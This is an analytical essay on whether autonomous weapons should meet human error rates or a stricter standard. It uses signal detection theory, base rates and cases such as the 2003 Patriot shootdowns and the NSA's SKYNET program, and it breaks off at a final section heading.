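# Should autonomous weapons be held to human error rates or to a stricter standard?

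## What does it mean to say an autonomous weapon is "better than human"?

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Sensor readings determine what it strikes and when. Diplomats have debated such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. A recurring argument for the weapons is that soldiers make deadly mistakes, so a machine that makes fewer should be acceptable. Whether this argument works depends on what counts as a mistake and how much better than a soldier the machine must be.

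### Which weapons are autonomous

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that the US Department of Defense, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war) all use roughly the definition just given. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight or radar signals, and the weapon fires when the readings fit a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who launched the weapon therefore does not choose the particular object or person it hits, and probably does not know the target in advance. A weapon can work this way without artificial intelligence.

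By this definition, autonomous weapons have long existed. A landmine is a crude example, whose target profile is enough weight on a plate. Many warships carry close-in weapon systems, rapid-firing guns that shoot down approaching missiles, and active protection systems do the same job for armoured vehicles. Some loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it, also qualify. Russia has used one, the Lancet, in Ukraine, though probably with a person supervising in most cases. A missile that locks on to a target a person has chosen does not qualify, and neither does software that only suggests targets to a commander.

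Lundgren and Wood think a definition that puts landmines, missile interceptors and armed drones in one class is too broad for most purposes. Narrower definitions also have problems. The British defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent, which allowed it to say that Britain had no such weapons. In September 2026 a UN group of government experts settled on wording close to the broad definition, covering weapons capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that whether a system counts depends on its capability, not its designers' purpose. The wording is not law, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a review conference in November ended without launching treaty negotiations.

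The definition is broad, and most of the existing weapons it covers do not raise the difficult form of the question about human error rates. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and nearly always under an operator who can intervene. Mines are the major exception, and their results were bad enough that many states banned the anti-personnel kind. The claim that a machine could be "better than human" concerns a harder setting, where the weapon meets a mixture of contacts, meaning people or objects that the shooter, human or machine, must classify as lawful targets or not. The ICRC sees military investment moving towards that setting, with more kinds of target and more offensive use.

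### The rules a shooter has to follow

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. Its central rule here is distinction, which allows a party to a conflict to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A tank is a military object by its nature, but a civilian truck is one only while an army uses it for something like carrying troops to the front. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on the conduct of attacks, a person counts as a civilian when there is doubt about whether they are one.

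The rule of proportionality protects civilians who are not the target of an attack. It forbids the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians: check the target, choose a weapon and time that limit the harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

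Soldiers are also protected from attack when they are surrendering or when wounds or sickness have left them defenceless. Recognising these soldiers is among the hardest tasks for a machine, because their status can change in seconds and no single agreed signal marks the change. Some states read a white flag as surrender and others as an offer to talk. The ICRC compares a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands with one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. The two movements may look much alike in sensor data.

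A mistaken engagement is an attack on a person or object that was not a lawful target, whether the victim is a farmer or a wounded infantryman. Avoiding such attacks is necessary but not sufficient for obeying the law. A weapon can correctly identify and hit a tank but also kill a busload of civilians beside it, and a count of misidentified targets would not include this breach of proportionality.

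### Arkin's argument

The most prominent advocate of the "better than human" argument is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* starts from the conduct of soldiers, and its main evidence is a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines who served in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people, even trained ones, to keep to the law of war in the horror of battle.

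In the same report, troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, and losing a team member was associated with more violations. Engineers can build a machine that has no anger or fear and does not need to protect itself. A frightened soldier who is unsure about a figure in a doorway may shoot first, whereas a robot can wait, move closer and risk destruction. Arkin adds that robots need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to bend new information to fit what they already expect, which may have contributed to the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Better sensors and the ability to combine information from many sources faster should also help. Finally, Arkin argues that a robot in a mixed unit could report violations by the humans alongside it, and that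 its presence might deter them.

Arkin infers from all this that machines could break the law of war less often than soldiers do. Even a machine that still makes errors can therefore reduce civilian deaths compared with real soldiers, so he considers research on it "worth pursuing vigorously".

The Iraq survey is weak support for this inference because it recorded attitudes and self-reported misconduct, not how often troops shot the wrong person. A machine without anger lacks a motive for cruelty, but it may be no better than a tired nineteen-year-old at telling a rifle from a rake. Arkin acknowledges this, listing software that can separate combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" still to be solved. Arkin also includes strategic usefulness and the punishment of a population among the reasons people kill civilians. Those are policies, and a commander who adopts one can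 use a machine without anger to carry it out.

Critics doubt that machines will ever manage the task of recognition. *Beyond the Ban*, by the legal scholars Trabucco and Heller, summarises the objections of the roboticist Noel Sharkey. He holds that sensors can establish little more than that something is a human, that the law contains no definition of a civilian that could be programmed, and that common-sense reasoning about a battlefield probably cannot be computed. Progress in AI could overcome the first and third objections. The second is harder to overcome because it concerns the law's categories, although a system that learned from examples would not need a written definition to perform well. Trabucco and Heller respond to such doubts by pointing to human cognitive failings, and they treat the question as empirical. They say nobody has yet systematically compared soldiers and machines.

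### Three conclusions that people draw from it

Even if machines can err less than soldiers, that could support any of three conclusions, which require different amounts of proof.

The mildest claim is that autonomous weapons are worth developing. A reasonable prospect of fewer civilian deaths may be enough to support this claim, provided that the research doesn't create dangers, such as the spread of the weapons, that outweigh that prospect. Arkin has consistently held this view.

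A stronger conclusion is that using autonomous weapons is permissible. The prospect of a benefit is not enough to support this, because real people are at risk. Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, requires the weapons to outperform soldiers on noncombatant casualties, opposes releasing them into war before the benefit has been demonstrated, and accepts a ban if the technology cannot reduce the harm. Arkin (2015) also confines the weapons to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone, alongside soldiers and in wars between states. It excludes counterinsurgencies because the weapons would encounter too many civilians. That restriction is sensible, but it fits poorly with the evidence, since the survey of human failings comes from Iraq, where American troops were fighting insurgents. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Thomas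 Simpson likewise argued in 2014 for regulating the weapons instead of banning them. Russia goes further. In the transcript of a September 2026 meeting to prepare the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate credits the weapons with large advantages under the law of war, sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and does not mention a test the weapons would first have to pass.

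The strongest conclusion is that using autonomous weapons is obligatory. Arkin raises this possibility by analogy with precision-guided bombs. Human Rights Watch has treated the use of those bombs in cities as a moral imperative, and an autonomous weapon that spared more civilians might create a similar duty. Trabucco and Heller quote Arkin calling such use "a moral requirement", but they themselves argue against a ban. They say that banning a machine that obeyed the law better than soldiers would mean choosing more deaths over fewer merely because humans did the killing. A ban could be wrong even if no one had a duty to use the machine. Establishing that duty would require showing that the weapon does better than every practical alternative, including a soldier advised by a good machine, an option Arkin welcomes.

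### The standards in dispute

People who reject or qualify Arkin's threshold have proposed others. Five candidates cover most of the debate:

- Human parity: the weapon errs no more than humans do in the same task.
- Significantly better than humans: the weapon errs less by a clear margin.
- As few errors as feasible: those who build and use the weapon reduce its errors as far as they practically can, whatever humans achieve.
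- Near-zero error: the weapon almost never attacks a protected contact, even where humans often do.
- Prohibition whatever the error rate: no level of performance makes the weapon acceptable.

Arkin's threshold falls between parity and the clear margin, since "outperform" does not specify by how much. Any standard that refers to humans also needs a baseline, the particular human performance the machine is compared with. Exhausted troops who have just lost a friend set a much lower baseline than rested troops with good optics and time to look, so a machine could pass against the first group and fail against the second.

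Several large organisations want to prohibit autonomous weapons, at least those aimed at people. Human Rights Watch (2021) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that operate without meaningful human control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of human rights groups, objects mainly that letting machines use lethal force is incompatible with human dignity. Someone who holds this view can accept every figure that supports Arkin's case and still object to the weapons.

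The ICRC also wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, but its case is partly about performance. It considers machines unable to recognize surrender or injury reliably, so it expects violations. A machine that recognized those signs better than soldiers do would refute this prediction. It would not weaken the ICRC's separate claim that the law requires humans to judge whether an attack is lawful and to answer for that judgement.

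### Two ways to be wrong

All the standards except outright prohibition refer to errors, and a shooter can make two kinds. One is a mistaken engagement. The other is a missed target, meaning a lawful target that the shooter did not attack because the shooter failed to recognise it or was too doubtful. A missed target leaves no body for an investigator to find, but the fighter who got away may go on to kill soldiers or the civilians the shooter was trying to protect.

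Arkin's threshold counts only noncombatant casualties, so a robot that never fires would literally meet it. Arkin plainly does not intend that, and asks for less civilian harm "while maintaining mission effectiveness". But this means comparing weapons with humans on both civilian harm and mission effectiveness, and a weapon can do better on one while doing worse on the other.

In an invented example, a human and a machine each meet 100 lawful targets and 100 protected contacts. The human attacks 64 of the lawful targets (a hit rate of 64%) and 5 of the protected contacts (a mistaken-engagement rate of 5%). The machine attacks 89 of the lawful targets and 10 of the protected contacts. The human makes 41 errors, 36 of them missed targets, and the machine makes 21, 11 of them missed targets. The machine makes about half as many errors as the human but attacks twice as many protected contacts.

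## How can accuracy be separated from readiness to shoot?

The invented machine is better than the invented human at telling lawful targets from protected contacts, but it also needs less evidence before it fires. Better discrimination can reduce both missed targets and mistaken engagements, whereas a greater readiness to fire reduces missed targets only by increasing mistaken engagements. A count of errors combines the effects of discrimination and readiness to fire. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, measures the two separately.

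The theory comes from radar and research on perception. A radar operator has to decide whether a faint blip is an aircraft or noise. An operator who reports every blip will miss no aircraft but raise many false alarms. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of ideal signal detectors in the 1950s at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, and their colleague Wilson Tanner applied it to human perception. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) used the approach to explain how people detect a light against a uniform background. Researchers now apply it to airport baggage screeners and to radiologists reading mammograms.

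### Two curves and a threshold

In *Signal Detection Theory*, the psychologist Landy introduces the theory with the example of a person on a foggy street who thinks someone may be approaching. The brain combines the sound of footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume into a single number, the strength of the evidence that somebody is there. That number is higher on average when somebody is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next because the fog shifts and the nervous system is noisy.

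A soldier at a checkpoint weighs the evidence that a person is a fighter. A long object in the person's hands strengthens it, and a child walking alongside weakens it. A machine uses sensor readings to compute a number for the strength of the evidence. Suppose a shooter meets thousands of contacts, and an analyst plots how often each strength of evidence occurs, with one curve for protected contacts and another for lawful targets. In the standard model, both curves are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same width. The curve for lawful targets lies further to the right, where the evidence is stronger, but the two overlap because some farmers look more like fighters than some fighters do.

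The shooter fires when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Because the curves overlap, no threshold avoids all errors, and every contact ends in one of four outcomes:

| | Shooter attacks | Shooter holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful target | Hit | Missed target |
| Protected contact | Mistaken engagement | Correct restraint |

The hit rate and the mistaken-engagement rate are enough to fill in the table, because each row adds up to 100%.

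### The formulas

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Its unit is the standard deviation, the usual measure of a bell curve's width. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the shooter is guessing. Place the zero of the evidence scale at the centre of the protected-contact curve, so that the centre of the lawful-target curve is at d′, and write *t* for the threshold. Then:

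- Mistaken-engagement rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)
- Hit rate = 1 − Φ(*t* − d′)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Each formula gives the share of a curve that lies beyond the threshold.

The human in the example has a d′ of 2.0 and a threshold of 1.645. In a bell curve, 5% of the area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so the human attacks 5% of protected contacts. The same threshold is 0.355 below the centre of the lawful-target curve, so the human attacks 64% of lawful targets. The machine has a d′ of 2.5 and a threshold of 1.28, which give a mistaken-engagement rate of 10% and a hit rate of 89%.

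Nobody can observe the evidence inside a soldier's head, so in practice analysts work backwards from the attacks they can count. They use the function *z*, which reverses Φ by turning a share into a position on the bell curve:

- d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(mistaken-engagement rate)
- *t* = −*z*(mistaken-engagement rate)

For the human, *z*(0.64) is about 0.36 and *z*(0.05) is −1.645, so d′ is 2.0. The calculation requires contacts of both types, because a test with only enemy fighters could not distinguish a perceptive shooter from one that fires at everything.

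### What one accuracy figure hides

A shooter can change its threshold for firing without becoming any better or worse at telling lawful targets from everyone else. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots every pair of rates the shooter can reach this way, with mistaken engagements on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical axis. The curve runs from a shooter that never fires, with both rates at zero, to one that attacks everything, with both at 100%. Between these ends, greater sensitivity, meaning a better ability to distinguish targets, moves the curve towards the top left corner, where a perfect shooter would hit every lawful target and spare everyone else.

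The table below shows some points on the curves of the invented human and machine. The last column gives the share of correct decisions if each meets equal numbers of lawful targets and protected contacts.

| Shooter and threshold | Mistaken-engagement rate | Hit rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 1.645 (original setting) | 5% | 64% | 79% |
| Human, 1.00 | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| Machine, 1.28 (original setting) | 10% | 89% | 89% |
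| Machine, 1.645 | 5% | 80% | 88% |
| Machine, 2.145 | 1.6% | 64% | 81% |

At the original settings, the machine is right 89% of the time and the human 79%, yet the machine attacks twice as many protected contacts. An engineer could fix this by raising the machine's threshold to 2.145. The machine would then find 64% of lawful targets, as the human does, and attack 1.6% of protected contacts, about a third of the human's rate. The machine's curve lies above the human's between the two ends, so for any human setting in that range, the machine has one that finds more lawful targets and attacks fewer protected contacts. Whether it spares more civilians in the field depends on which setting its owners use.

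The human's two rows show the risk of making accuracy the goal. Lowering the threshold to 1.00 would raise the human's accuracy from 79% to 84%, but it would also triple the number of protected contacts attacked. A threshold of 1.00 is halfway between the centres of the human's two curves, which is where accuracy is highest when the two groups are equally common. The machine's original threshold is already almost at the halfway point between its own curves. About half of the machine's ten-point lead in accuracy therefore comes from the human's caution, not from a weaker ability to recognise targets.

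An article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar example from memory research. Two people try to tell faces they have studied from new ones, and one gets 84% right and the other 74%. The lower scorer recognises 98% of the studied faces but also claims to remember half of the new ones. Both have a d′ of 2.0, which means their memories are equally good and they differ only in how readily they say they remember a face.

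### People choose the threshold

A mine-detection experiment shows how an accuracy figure can hide such a choice. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) gave 70 people a simulated aid that drew a box around possible mines in sonar images. At one setting, the aid gave false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. At the other, it gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. The researchers kept the aid's d′ at 2.0 and its accuracy at 83% at both settings, so a navy could not tell them apart by accuracy alone.

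Real mine-detection systems usually have a low threshold, because a missed mine can sink a ship, while a false alarm only requires an operator to look again. Knocton and colleagues note that the systems' actual parameters are not public. With an autonomous weapon, nobody looks again, so a false alarm becomes an attack. A person still chooses the threshold, whether an engineer during design or a commander before launch. A developer who just trains a system to be right as often as possible has also chosen one, because that goal treats killing a civilian and missing a fighter as equally bad. The best threshold depends on how common lawful targets are and how bad each error is, neither of which can be determined from an accuracy figure.

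Commanders influence soldiers' thresholds for firing through orders and training, and experimenters can do the same with a story. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) reports that volunteers in pilot studies worried so much about shooting friendly soldiers that they became overly cautious. For the main experiments, the researchers therefore told participants that enemy fighters were planning to attack an orphanage. A story can make a person readier to fire, but it cannot fix the threshold at a chosen value, and Landy cites experiments in which people's thresholds drifted during a single block of trials. An engineer can set a machine's threshold exactly and keep it there, which is an advantage only if the people in charge choose a strict setting.

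### What happens when people use identification aids

A soldier with a good identification aid is a more demanding human baseline than a soldier without one. Bryant and Smith tested two aids on 24 volunteers, who played an infantry soldier guarding a checkpoint in a modified video game. Figures crossed the scene one at a time, and the players had to shoot enemies and spare friendly soldiers, judging by weapon, uniform, walk and whether the figure was aiming a rifle. Each volunteer played without an aid, with a rifle-mounted device that showed a blue light when it detected a friend, and with a handheld map of friendly positions. Both aids significantly increased hits and reduced shootings of friends. A lower threshold for shooting would have increased both, so the aids must have moved the players to a higher ROC curve by making them better at telling friends from enemies.

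The benefit depended on fresh data. In a second experiment with another 24 volunteers, the researchers delayed the map by ten seconds. The players shot significantly more friends, even after a warning about the delay, while their hit rate stayed above 90%. The change in d′ was not significant. By the formula, sensitivity falls when mistaken engagements rise at the same hit rate, so the sample was probably too small to measure the drop. The devices also can't tell civilians from enemies, because they recognise friends by the equipment those friends carry. When the light stays off, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose device has failed.

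Detection aids also change how ready their users are to act. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, had 28 soldiers look for simulated human targets by day and by night. The aid improved detection, especially at night, and the soldiers identified highlighted figures better than unmarked ones. When the researchers made the aid more likely to highlight hostile figures or friendly ones, the soldiers' own thresholds also shifted. Knocton and colleagues saw a similar effect in participants who did not know the aid's setting: they became readier to report a mine when the aid gave more false alarms, although mines were no more common. Participants who knew the setting barely changed. A designer's choice of threshold can therefore influence decisions that are nominally left to a human, and telling the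 human about the threshold seems to reduce that influence.

An aid does not always improve performance. The mine hunters were right on 81% to 82% of images with the aid and on 84% in their second block without it. They were university students, who may be slower than trained sonar operators to notice an aid's mistakes. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people worked with an aid that had a d′ of 3, making it more sensitive than either shooter in the invented example, but they did little better than the least efficient models of how a person and a machine might combine their judgements. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports that an aid for detecting undersea threats gave no benefit at times of day when people were alert, though detection with it did not decline as they tired.

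One reason for these poor results is that people find it hard to judge when an aid deserves trust. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated drone mission. 135 participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian and then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice had a d′ of zero. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than chance. The results show how readily people abandon a sound judgement, but the task tested memory for symbols, so the figures do not predict error rates in real strikes.

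People also reject good advice. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner after overriding a combat system that had correctly identified it as civilian. The paper's experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The public's answers came from an earlier study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which randomly varied whether the advice was correct. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. Military training may explain this, but the researchers say they cannot prove it.

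Nobody can therefore calculate an aided soldier's performance from the separate scores of the soldier and the aid. Anyone who wants to use aided soldiers as the human baseline has to test them using the aid.

### Limits of the model

The formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide, but there is little reason to expect that of real targets. Lawful targets range from a tank in the open to a fighter in ordinary clothes, so the evidence for them may vary more than the evidence for civilians. This matters when predicting how a weapon would perform at an untested setting. Suppose testers have measured only the machine's original rates of 10% and 89%, and engineers raise the threshold until it hits 64% of lawful targets. If the widths are equal, its mistaken-engagement rate falls to 1.6%. If the lawful-target curve is half as wide as the civilian curve, the rate falls only to 4.3%, just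 below the human's 5%. If it is twice as wide, the rate falls to about 0.1%. Testers would therefore have to check the predicted 1.6% at the setting the weapon will use. Unequal widths can also make the ROC curves of two shooters cross, so that one is better at strict settings and the other at loose ones.

The model also reduces all the evidence to one number. In principle this loses nothing, because Landy shows that an ideal observer needs only the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observations would be if the contact were a lawful target, divided by how probable they would be if it were not. Real shooters may weigh the evidence less well, and differently from each other. A soldier may rely on how a farmer moves and a machine on the shape of what he is carrying, so the same man can seem harmless to one and threatening to the other. The basic model also treats each contact as a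 single decision on a fixed amount of evidence, but a real shooter can often wait and look again. A robot that can accept the risk of moving closer, as Arkin proposes, gains sensitivity as well as caution.

The hardest problem is that a person's legal status depends on conduct and context as well as appearance. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were harmed. Attackers who mistook civilians for fighters had often linked intelligence to the wrong person or place, or had seen hostile intent in innocent behaviour. A sharper image would not necessarily have corrected those beliefs. Sometimes the shooter lacks the decisive fact, as when a pilot using an infrared sensor cannot make out the red cross on a hospital roof.

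An average rate can hide this problem. If the machine's sensors can detect a uniform and a rifle but not that a soldier is too badly wounded to fight, that soldier produces the same evidence as one who is still fighting. At the strict setting, the machine would attack about 64% of such wounded soldiers, but its overall mistaken-engagement rate would still be close to 1.6% if nearly all the protected contacts in the test were ordinary civilians.

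## How does the mix of fighters and civilians change the result?

The share of wrong strikes, meaning the share of all attacks that fall on protected contacts, depends partly on the shooter and partly on the base rate, the proportion of lawful targets among all contacts in a given place and time. In a village with one fighter and 300 farmers, a shooter with a mistaken-engagement rate of 5% would attack about 15 farmers and at most one fighter, so most of the attacks would be wrong.

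### From error rates to wrong strikes

Suppose a shooter meets *N* contacts and the base rate is *p*. There are then *pN* lawful targets and (1 − *p*)*N* protected contacts. With a hit rate *h* and a mistaken-engagement rate *f*, the shooter attacks *hpN* lawful targets and *f*(1 − *p*)*N* protected contacts. Dividing the wrong attacks by all attacks gives:

- Share of wrong strikes = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *hp*]

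This is a form of Bayes' rule, used here to convert the chance that a civilian is attacked into the chance that an attacked person is a civilian. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies the same rule to people flagged by surveillance software, under the heading of a "base-rate trap".

The table shows the formula's results for the invented human (hit rate 64%, mistaken-engagement rate 5%) and the invented machine (89% and 10%). Each meets 1,000 contacts.

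| Base rate | Shooter | Lawful targets attacked | Protected contacts attacked | Share of wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Human | 320 | 25 | 7% |
| 50% | Machine | 445 | 50 | 10% |
| 10% | Human | 64 | 45 | 41% |
| 10% | Machine | 89 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | Human | 6.4 | 49.5 | 89% |
| 1% | Machine | 8.9 | 99 | 92% |

Neither shooter gets worse at telling fighters from civilians between the top and bottom of the table. The share of the human's strikes that are wrong rises from 7% to 89% only because fighters become scarce. The human's and machine's shares also converge, which can mislead. At a base rate of 1%, 92% of the machine's strikes are wrong, close to the human's 89%, but the machine attacks twice as many protected contacts.

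The mix of fighters and civilians can even change whether the machine or the human makes fewer errors in total. When 50% of contacts are lawful targets, the machine makes about half as many errors as the human. At 10% it makes more, 101 against 81, because the human's weakness is missing targets and there are now fewer targets to miss. The two are equal when about one contact in six is a lawful target. Whether the machine "errs less than a human" can therefore depend on the district where it is used.

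Raising the machine's threshold reduces wrong strikes, but they remain common where fighters are rare. At the strict setting, the machine finds 64% of lawful targets and attacks 1.6% of protected contacts. Wrong strikes then make up 2% of its total when half the contacts are fighters, 18% when a tenth are, and 71% when one in a hundred is. In that last case, a shooter that still found 64% of the fighters could attack no more than about one in 1,400 protected contacts if wrong strikes were to stay at or below a tenth of the total. In the standard model, that requires a sensitivity of about 3.5, well above the machine's 2.5.

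### Why an error rate does not carry over

Suppose a manufacturer tests the machine on equal numbers of fighters and civilians and correctly reports that 90% of its attacks hit lawful targets. In a town where one contact in ten is a fighter, an army should expect only 50% of the machine's attacks to hit lawful targets. The manufacturer ought to report the hit rate and the mistaken-engagement rate separately, so that the army can put its own base rate into the formula.

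That correction works only if the army knows the base rate, and it rarely will. Nobody takes a census of fighters, and their share of the people present can change within hours as civilians flee or return. The base rate also depends on what the sensors pick out as a contact. On the same street, a weapon that screens everyone has a lower base rate than one that screens only people carrying long objects.

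The correction also assumes that the two rates stay the same in the new place. In a region where farmers carry rifles to protect themselves from thieves, civilians look more like fighters, and a threshold that spared 90% of civilians elsewhere will spare fewer. An army can find out how many fewer only by testing how the system classifies the people who live there, or a good imitation of them.

### The Patriot shootdowns

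The 2003 invasion of Iraq produced a well-documented case of these problems. Patriot is a ground-based system that uses radar and a computer to track and classify flying objects, and missiles to shoot them down. In its automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the record of the about 60 Patriot units in the war. The units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They engaged nine, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members.

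The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery sent the aircraft an electronic friend-or-foe query and got no reply, most likely because the aircraft's identification system had lost power without the crew knowing. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

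The British inquiry found several contributing causes, two of which concern the base rate. The computer's criteria were very broad because they were based on the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The crew's training had also focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. SpaceWar's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* adds that no Iraqi aircraft were flying, which made such a missile unlikely. A battery that took this into account would have required much stronger evidence before firing.

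The second shootdown happened after commanders had tried to add a safeguard, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory. Units kept their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Then electromagnetic interference created a false missile track on the radar. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile where the computer had predicted one, and its own seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

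Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. There, the commander would accept a high risk of error, and there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot applied the same logic in lower, more crowded airspace. The Defense Science Board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. But the operators faced nine missile engagements in 30 days, amid some 41,000 sorties by friendly aircraft.

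Two friendly losses in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 0.005%, which seems excellent, but those two were also 18% of the 11 objects the Patriots shot down. Both figures are correct, and they differ because friendly sorties far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had hit them all, the same two losses would have been 0.2% of the objects shot down.

Patriot's true mistaken-engagement rate could be higher or lower than 0.005%. Many sorties never came within reach of a battery, and if only a tenth did, the rate was 0.05%. But several batteries could track one aircraft many times during a flight, and the board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. Counting each observation as a contact would make the rate far lower. The 2 in 11 figure doesn't depend on how contacts are counted, but it is based on so few events that one fewer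 friendly shootdown would have made it 1 in 10.

The hit rate is just as hard to determine. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, and Patriots engaged nine of them. Four of the others were out of range, and one exploded soon after launch. The Army did not officially account for the remaining nine, although its report implied that Patriot crews may have ignored at least three because they posed no threat.

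After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in that war. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to get permission, so the rule protected aircraft by largely giving up defence against ballistic missiles, though Iraq happened to fire no more of them.

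People also shoot down friendly aircraft by mistake when the sky is crowded with them. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) reports that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es at the start of the Iran war in March 2026, though all six crew members survived. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American aircraft brought down another, an F-16, near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Nobody can compare these shooters' error rates with Patriot's without knowing how many friendly aircraft they encountered and did not shoot at.

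### Screening a whole population

Base rates are lowest when a government searches an entire population for a few suspects. In about 2012, the US National Security Agency was testing a programme called SKYNET, which looked for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani mobile phone records. Leaked slides, which The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015), describe searching about 55 million phone numbers for travel and calling patterns like those of known couriers. One version had a false alarm rate of 0.18% when set to miss half of the couriers. More training data cut this to 0.008%.

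Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) translates the 0.18% false-alarm rate into about 99,000 people wrongly flagged. The better version's lower rate would still wrongly flag 4,400. The share of flags that were wrong depends on how many couriers there were, which the slides do not state. If there had been 1,000, an invented figure, the better version would have flagged 500 of them and 4,400 other people, so about 90% of its flags would have been wrong.

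Even these rates are unreliable. The NSA calculated its miss rate from only seven known couriers. An early version of the software did "much worse" when the analysts compared couriers with phone users who had never left Pakistan and Afghanistan, which is direct evidence that an error rate can change with the population. In Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, the data scientist Patrick Ball calls the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the software.

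One of the highest-scoring numbers probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose reporting took him to the places couriers go. The analysts were encouraged that 21 of the 500 top-scoring numbers were already "tasked", or marked for surveillance. That is far more than chance would produce, but the owners of the other 479 may or may not have been couriers.

The claim that SKYNET may have killed thousands goes beyond this evidence. The slides contain nothing about strikes, and a flag may lead only to further investigation. An analyst who checks each flag against other sources starts with a much higher base rate of militants than the software did. The danger comes from treating the flag as the decision to strike. The same arithmetic applies to any later system that scores a population, such as Israel's Lavender, which rated people in Gaza as suspected militants.

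### People change when targets become rare

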